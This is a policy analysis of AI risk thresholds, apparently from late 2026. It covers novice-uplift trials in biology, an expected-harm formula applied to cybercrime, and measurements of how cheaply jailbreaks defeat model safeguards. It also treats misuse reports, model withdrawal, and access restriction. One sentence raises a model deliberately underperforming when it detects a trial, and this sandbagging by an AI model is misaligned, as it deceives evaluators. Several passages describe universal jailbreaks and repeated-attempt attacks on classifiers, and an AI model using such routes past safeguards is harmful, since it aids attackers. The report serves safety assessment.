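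The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.79, 95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The two groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although the AI group succeeded more often on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers then divided the tasks into 22 steps and compared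 the share of each group that reached each step. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of them.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

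That small number limits what the trial can rule out. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a real increase from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means well over a doubling.

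The trial's records suggest why AI helped so little. Models often gave wrong answers about DNA assembly, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

### Larger effects on written work

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored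 higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so the novices were probably not using them as well as they could have.

A government trial had a similar result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this figure is not a risk ratio. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the share.

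The difference in tasks most likely explains why Hong's participants gained less than Zhang's. On a computer, a model can supply the whole answer, but in a laboratory a person has to carry out each step and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot trial with staff at Los Alamos, says that for untrained people skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. Both teams recruited novices. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both teams used leading models from the middle of 2025. Safeguards can't explain it either, because Hong's participants had models without the usual classifiers.

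That barrier may not be permanent. AISI reports that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. Better models may also have increased the effect of model access on written work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND, in which access to the models of that time made no significant difference to the quality of plans for a biological attack. The later trials found larger effects, but they used different people, tasks and graders, so better models are only one possible reason for the difference.

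Few developers had run such trials by the middle of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic has also tested several generations of its models with experts, which comes closest to a dose-response experiment. According to Anterola and colleagues, experts with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on a written protocol as experts without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 scored higher on the company's capability index (about 152, compared with 145).

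This could mean that general capability predicts uplift poorly, but the groups were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so the pattern could be chance. A model that detected the trial might also have deliberately underperformed. A trial this small can't distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2, so whether a model crosses the warning level depends partly on chance.

### What a dose-response curve would require

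Some researchers have looked for a dose-response relation between how much people use a model and whether they succeed at a task. In Hong's trial, participants who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which the researchers concluded "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". In AISI's laboratory studies, by contrast, people who interacted more with the model succeeded more often.

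Neither result is conclusive, because participants chose how much to use the AI system. Struggling participants may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit, and diligent participants may both ask more and succeed more, which would exaggerate it. Toxicologists avoid this problem by assigning each rat a dose.

For a threshold, the more useful dose is the model's capability. Researchers would have to give the same task to similar groups of people, each with a model of a different strength. Suppose they wanted to detect a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate in Hong's internet group. By a standard calculation, they would need about 250 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of success.[^]

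A trial comparing five models and a group without AI would need 1,500 people, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks. Developers would probably replace the models before the results appeared.

Even a trial of that size would measure the average effect on ordinary volunteers, while the harm might come from a few unusual people. Suppose one novice in a thousand could succeed with a model's help but would fail without it. A million users would include about a thousand such people, but a group of 77 would have only a 7 per cent chance of including one, so the trial would probably miss this effect.

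Attackers may also have more skill, time and money than volunteers. They may work in teams, while Hong's participants worked alone and stopped after eight weeks. But those participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to obtain materials. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

An uplift trial can therefore provide good evidence of a particular model's effect on how particular people perform a particular task. Applying the result to attackers requires extrapolating, as toxicologists do from rats to people. Toxicologists can test their extrapolation on chemicals for which they have data from both, but nobody has comparable data on how success at a proxy task relates to success at a real attack.

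### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Risk models use calculation to link capability to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that a company or, preferably, a regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit, and the company would use those capabilities as its thresholds for everyday decisions.

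One argument for this order is that a company that fixes its limit in advance can't decide after a worrying test to accept more risk. A common limit also helps a company divide its safety spending consistently between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The limit can have two levels. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

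The main objection to risk thresholds, which participants in the summit discussion also raised, is that AI risk is hard to estimate. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept these objections, so they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds and release decisions but not determine them.

Anterola and colleagues turn this approach into a formula. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success:

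expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is calculated as the difference between the harm with AI and the harm without it. This added harm is then multiplied by a number for the release condition, which is 1 for a public service, above 1 for downloadable weights and below 1 for restricted access.

Here is an example with invented round numbers. Without AI, criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year. Two per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million:

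1,000 × 0.02 × $10 million = $200 million a year

With a publicly available model, they make 1,500 attempts and 4 per cent succeed:

1,500 × 0.04 × $10 million = $600 million a year

The model adds $400 million a year. It would add $800 million if the multiplier for downloadable weights were 2, and $20 million if the multiplier for selected users were 0.05.

Suppose officials set a risk threshold of $250 million a year in added harm. The public service exceeds it, but access for selected users does not. The officials can also work backwards from this figure to a capability threshold. At that limit, total harm from this fraud would be $450 million, which corresponds to 45 successes, or 3 per cent of 1,500 attempts. The capability threshold for a public service would therefore be the level of ability that raises criminals' success rate to 3 per cent. Testers would still need to know which test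 score corresponds to that level, which a dose-response curve would show.

Errors in such a calculation also multiply. If each of the three factors could be half or twice its assumed value, the $600 million could be anything from $75 million to $4.8 billion. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that an estimate for a rare catastrophe may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single risk score can hide this uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

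### An estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so even the current level of harm is poorly known.

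The team divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each, it assumed how many extra attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed. From these assumptions, it estimated that making the model available as a public service would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

| Release condition | Assumed multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
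| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Selected users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for selected users varies with the attacker. Identity checks should stop most low-skilled criminals, but a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company. Anterola and colleagues chose all the multipliers and most of the other inputs themselves, and they describe the results as illustrative. They call for audits to replace these assumptions with measurements, such as how often impostors pass the identity checks.

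The model's performance on the advanced hacking test that the team considers the best indicator of risk accounts for only about a quarter of the estimated $67.9 billion in harm. About $50 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the team credits with 2 completions in 10 attempts, would add $55.9 billion.

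Even that quarter depends on a doubtful assumption. The team used the 6-in-10 completion rate on the simulated network as the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on real companies, although the simulation had no active defenders. When the team multiplied estimates for the separate stages of an attack, it got a success rate of 8.4 per cent, about a seventh as high. The team does not resolve this conflict. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

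The team also assumed that AI gives defenders no help, which may make the estimate too high. If better defences prevented half of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. However, the estimate may be too low because it counts only extra attempts and leaves out any improvement in attacks that criminals would have made anyway. The team assumed 50,000 attempts a year to break into large companies for ransom, half of them successful. If AI raised that success rate to 60 per cent, this alone would add $20 billion.

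The team is confident only that public release would add more than $1 billion a year. It takes that figure from SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident. The team's central estimate is $67.9 billion, and its other assumptions would together have to be 68 times too high for the estimate to fall below $1 billion. The conclusion is therefore more reliable than the central estimate itself. An increase of $67.9 billion would still be hard to confirm from crime statistics, because it is about 14 per cent of the estimated yearly total, far less than the uncertainty in that total.

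The team also proposes a capability threshold for cyberattacks, under which a developer should add safeguards once its model completes the whole simulated attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. It justifies the threshold as the point where a model goes from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it, and says the threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. The team therefore did not use its expected-harm model, the best-developed example of one, to set the threshold, although Koessler and colleagues had hoped such models would be used that way.

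### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set a numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that estimates of attempts, successes and losses have to come from expert judgement. Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts have at least some data on all three.

The team divides a biological attack into stages and multiplies the probabilities of completing each one. Some stages mainly require information, while others require materials or practical skill. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting the information right and a 1 per cent chance of doing the practical work, so the overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. A model that supplied perfect information could raise the overall chance only to 1 per cent, whereas help that raised the practical chance to 10 per cent would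 raise the overall chance to 5 per cent.

Most biology tests measure knowledge, and models already score near the maximum on some of them. Higher scores on those tests would add little to the risk in this calculation. The risk depends more on how much models help with practical work, and Hong's trial is the largest source of evidence on that. Its pooled estimate is 1.42, with an interval that includes both no effect and a doubling.

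The team describes a possible biological threshold. It would apply when experts estimated, allowing for uncertainty, that AI multiplied an attacker's chance of success by some agreed factor, such as 2, mainly by helping with the practical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that different companies accept. Structured interviews with specialists could supply them, with a range for each, but there would be almost no real attacks to check them against.

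## Deployed systems: adversarial users and uses that cannot be separated

Before a model is released, analysts have to guess how often its safeguards will fail and how many people will try to defeat them. After release, outside testers can measure how well the safeguards hold, and developers' records of banned accounts show some of the attempts.

Some people who want an AI system's help with an attack look for gaps in its safeguards and can share what they find, whereas a solvent's properties don't change in response to a workplace exposure limit. These gaps are hard to close partly because attackers often want the same abilities that honest users need.

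### How well safeguards hold

Developers protect a public service in layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers), monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use, and ban offenders. A jailbreak is any method of getting past these layers. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same model.

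By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But finding jailbreaks had become harder. On one system, the Institute's experts took 10 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. On another, released six months later, they took more than 7 hours and had to develop a new method.

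That comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort the developer puts into them.

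FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has estimated the cost of defeating models' safeguards. For FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers built software that combines known types of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They then calculated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak for cybersecurity alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

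AISI's experts defeated every system and FAR.AI's software defeated only two of four, but the two tests simulated different attackers. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and deliberately held some attacks back. An expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The $14,000 figure is therefore the cost of one kind of search, and an expert with a new idea might spend much less.

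Attackers can also choose which model to attack, so strong safeguards on two models do little to stop someone with $58 to spend unless only those two have the ability that person needs. Toxicologists have no equivalent problem, because a badly enforced limit on one solvent doesn't make another more dangerous.

A classifier that blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests can still fail against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 95 per cent for 300. In practice the attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures. Developers can also detect repeated attempts and close an account after, for example, 50 blocked requests. Monitoring accounts may therefore matter as much as improving the classifier.

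AISI can test models before release only because companies cooperate. It has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). FAR.AI's approach works on any public service, but only after attackers can use that service too.

### What misuse reports record

Developers also publish reports on the misuse they have caught. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56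 per cent in the second.

That increase may be real, but Anthropic designed the rating system and analysed only the accounts for which it had enough detail. The company may also have become better at spotting serious operations.

The same Anthropic data show that the number of techniques an attacker uses can stop being a reliable measure of danger. Security analysts often judge attackers partly by how many distinct techniques they use from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. The least skilled attackers in the data used about 16 and the most skilled about 20, a small difference because AI supplied much of the expertise. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It was dangerous because the AI system carried out so much of the attack without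 human help, which the catalogue has no entry for.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One operator targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to update its tools whenever security products detected them. Anthropic considers this operator's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Another attacker broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a third case, an intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

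The company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or the Mythos models. The models' safeguards may have deterred attackers. But Fable 5 had been on general release for only about two months of the period, and attackers may have avoided detection or preferred models with weaker safeguards.

These reports miss undetected misuse, which makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a service each year. If the developer catches 10 per cent of them one year and 15 per cent the next, its count rises from 100 to 150 even though misuse has not changed. A fall would be just as ambiguous, since attackers might have given up or learned to hide. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and similar abuse are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

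Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer sees how they use it. Doctors can find a poison in a patient's blood, but a company that discovers a break-in often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. Anthropic adds that investigators can no longer reliably infer who carried out an attack from how sophisticated it was.

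### Withdrawing a model, and why downloads prevent it

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then reported a way to bypass its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

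Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

The suspension may have prevented little harm. Anthropic tested less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. The company had a commercial interest in that finding, but comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test of whether a jailbreak matters. The suspension also took Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, away from organisations that were using it to defend their software. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June. Still, a single company stopped all use of both models,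 repaired a weakness and restored the service within three weeks.

A developer that releases downloadable weights can take the file off its website, but it can't delete the copies other people have made, add a classifier to them, or stop users from disabling one. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals. For reasons like these, Anterola and colleagues' model of expected harm uses a higher multiplier for downloadable weights than for a public service.

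Published model weights are harder to recall than older products. A drug company can trace a contaminated batch to pharmacies by its lot number, and patients eventually use up any tablets the recall misses. Copies of a weights file don't run out or expire, so a developer that publishes weights has to judge the model's risk correctly before release.

Downloadable models let hospitals use AI without sending patient records to another company, and let researchers examine how the models work. The risk they add depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. AISI found that on cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The security company F5 cites a similar figure from Epoch AI, an average gap of four months in general capability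 since January 2026.

That gap gives defenders limited time to prepare. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two newer OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first previewed in June, never did. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's public service keeps those safeguards on, but anyone who downloaded an equally capable open-weight model could run it without them.

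### Why nuclear security and export control cope better

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to defend against a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers they should expect, including their skills, weapons and possible help from an insider. AI developers could specify an attacker in the same way. FAR.AI's estimates already do so roughly by stating what an attacker would spend.

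Scarcity also makes plutonium easier to guard. A thief has to take it from a particular site, where accountants can discover the loss, whereas copying a model's weights file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A hole in one plant's fence doesn't give a thief access to other plants, but anyone can use a jailbreak posted online until the developer blocks it.

Export officials control less scarce goods, and some smugglers evade them. But a smuggled chip is still a physical object in one place, and an exporter has a delivery address and time to investigate the buyer. The order on Fable 5 applied export control to a service that people abroad could reach within seconds, and the seller had no equivalent way to check buyers.

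Chips put some limit on the use of downloaded models. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. There are 2.8 trillion of them, according to F5, and compressed to half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that many, but renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $36 an hour. Export controls may stop a country from training a model like this or offering it to millions of people, but they are much less likely to stop a small group from using it.

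### One ability, two uses

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could use the same ability to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. By June it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

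The size of that leap depended on the task. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice, the skill defenders need most.

Later in the year, a purely defensive project used a closely related skill. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work by Anthropic and a partner called Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check each proof line by line. One set of proofs establishes that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. In some cases Claude first found and repaired bugs that would have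 made the property false, which are the same bugs an attacker looks for.

The same person can even put a system to both uses. According to Anthropic's September report, an attacker who had broken into several companies and extorted them also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 that two of them offered for responsible reports of security flaws.

In biology, too, the same help can serve legitimate and harmful uses. Researchers use plasmids, small rings of DNA, to carry genes into cells. AISI's tests suggest that AI might cut the time needed to design a plasmid from weeks to days, although the models it tested still struggled to complete a whole design. Faster design could help both gene-therapy researchers and someone trying to assemble a virus. Current models are also better than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, a problem that students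 and would-be attackers both face.

A general-purpose AI system has many more uses than most dual-use goods. The chemical phosgene has a few industrial uses and can also kill people. Anthropic's September report covers hacking, political influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and attempts to copy its models. The people responsible used the same few Claude models that other customers use for ordinary work.

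Safety standards for physical products call for manufacturers to describe the intended use and any misuse they can foresee. For a lawnmower, the list is manageable. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations working with AI do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A company that tried would have to consider most of the things people do with language and computers. It can set separate thresholds for biology and hacking, but these would not cover a harm nobody had thought to include. Success in one subject also doesn't carry over to others. AISI found that models with strong biological safeguards could be made to comply much sooner with other requests they were meant to refuse.

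### Sorting the requests

If a developer can't separate the abilities, it can try to separate the requests. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four groups.

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's security by trying to break in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
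| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that every security ability is dual use to some degree, but it prohibits those in the prohibited group because they help attackers much more than defenders. In the second group, the harmful and legitimate versions of a task can look identical. They differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and the text of a request seldom proves either. A classifier given only the text must therefore block some honest professionals or let some criminals through.

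The treatment also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no widely available model can find, but it sees a benefit in letting the model find the rest, since defenders need to fix them. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would give attackers nothing new because every security scanner detects the flaw.

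US officials reasoned similarly when they set export limits for computers just above what manufacturers would soon sell in bulk. In both cases the threshold moves as the market advances, even though the harm a given machine or answer can do may stay the same. The approach makes sense for one company, which gains little by withholding what its competitors provide. But if every developer follows it, the least cautious one largely decides what all of them allow.

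### Leaving an ability out of training

A developer could instead try to prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous ability. If that worked, it would also solve the problem of downloadable weights, because users would have no safeguard to remove.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth.

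This is probably because most of the ability came from elsewhere. Someone who thoroughly understands how programs work and can plan a long series of steps already has much of what hacking requires. To remove the remaining hacking ability, a developer would have to weaken those skills, which would make the model worse at programming. The score also applies only to the model as Moonshot built it. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

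Ordinary users seem to have lost little. Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index of general ability, though it might have scored higher with the missing material. Measuring the loss would require testing both versions on everyday programming and on defensive security work, where the loss would probably be greatest.

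Removing harmful sources from training data may work better for biology than for hacking. AISI describes early evidence that this can keep a model from learning dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones, though it remains unclear how precisely it works in practice. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous appears in a fairly small specialist literature, and a model can't easily work it out from general reasoning because much of it comes from experiments. A model can more easily work out how to hack, because it gets instant feedback on its attempts. If this explanation is right, developers can remove narrow abilities that depend on rare facts more cleanly than those that come from general skill.

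### A line on ability or a line on access

Regulators allow plants to make dual-use chemicals and check what they do with that ability. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member countries to declare any plant that makes more than a tonne of it a year. Inspectors can visit the plant, take samples and compare what it produced with what it sold. The treaty's ban depends on the plant's purpose, and these checks on quantity and place give inspectors evidence of it.

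AI developers have weaker evidence of purpose than chemical inspectors do. When a user asks a model to find a flaw in some code, the developer can't tell from the request where the user will apply the answer. Amounts also matter less, because a single serious flaw may be enough for a large attack. But a developer that hosts its own model can record every request, while inspectors visit a plant only occasionally. Someone who asks about one company's software every day for a month, and can show that they work there, is probably a defender.

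A capability threshold can't determine who should have access to a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, so they fall on the same side of any such threshold. Their releases differ in risk because Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders with fewer. Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not depend on a published cyber threshold either. Anterola and colleagues note that the company had dropped the cyber category from its safety framework in February 2026, two months before that decision.

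Other developers and governments have restricted access to models. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, reportedly because of concerns about hacking. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI called this a short-term step and did not want it to become the default. One reason not to make it the default is that a list of trusted partners favours large, well-known organisations, even though a small hospital may need help with its software just as badly.

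People can get around access rules by stealing credentials or faking an identity, weaknesses that chemical plant inspectors would recognise. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole one company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They would have looked like a paying customer to the service. Government hackers who pose as a legitimate company are a similar problem. A developer can reduce these risks by limiting what each customer may do and looking for sudden changes in behaviour, but this requires continuous work after release.

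For hacking, limiting access fits better than banning the ability, because defenders need the ability and training can't cleanly remove it. A capability threshold is still useful for deciding when to start restricting access. For knowledge that helps very few honest people, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, limiting the ability itself may be better, since little is lost by removing it.

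An access line also lasts only while no equally capable model is available to download. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Epoch AI's finding that Mythos was ahead of the trend suggests that its lead may have lasted longer. But the Center for AI Safety reported in summer 2026 that the Chinese security company 360 had announced a tool with cyber abilities equivalent to those of Mythos. AISI calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". The buffer's value depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

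## Published thresholds and release records: how fast a line goes out of date

Dated records of releases, test scores and policy revisions give some idea of how long an AI threshold stays useful. Open-weight models trail leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and a leading developer usually replaces its own best model at least once in that time. Assessors may still be studying one model when its successor comes out.

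### Releases, tests and task lengths

On Epoch AI's capability index, which lists release dates beside scores, Anthropic beat its own best score twice between June 2024 and February 2025, about once every four months. Over the next nine months it did so four times, about once every ten weeks. Google DeepMind moved faster still in autumn 2026, releasing four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, was released on 18 November.

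Counting releases can exaggerate the pace, because a developer can divide the same progress into smaller steps. Claude Opus 4.1 scored less than one point above Claude Opus 4, well within the index's margin of error. But assessors have to test a new release before they know how large the gain is. Hong and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models, for example, appeared in February 2026, when Anthropic alone had already released at least three newer models.

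Tests also go out of date. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, stayed useful for about four years. Lee reports that scores rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 to 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent, and about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so there is almost no improvement left to measure. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, stayed useful for 14 months. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the benchmark saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

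Saturation matters for safety because developers use hard tests to rule out dangerous abilities. Once every new model passes a test, assessors can no longer use it to identify which models need stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues excluded one set of questions about biological threats from their main indicators for this reason, after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had saturated it.

Replacing a test takes time and money. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

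METR uses these tasks to estimate the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models went from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Those two points alone imply a slightly slower doubling, every 4.2 months. At METR's rate, the growth in one year is

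2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

so models would reach a threshold set at ten times today's task length in about a year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already found tenfold yearly growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether its models could work independently by using tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. By METR's central estimates, GPT-5 could handle tasks of about 3 hours in August 2025, near the bottom of that range, and six months later, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, above the top of it.

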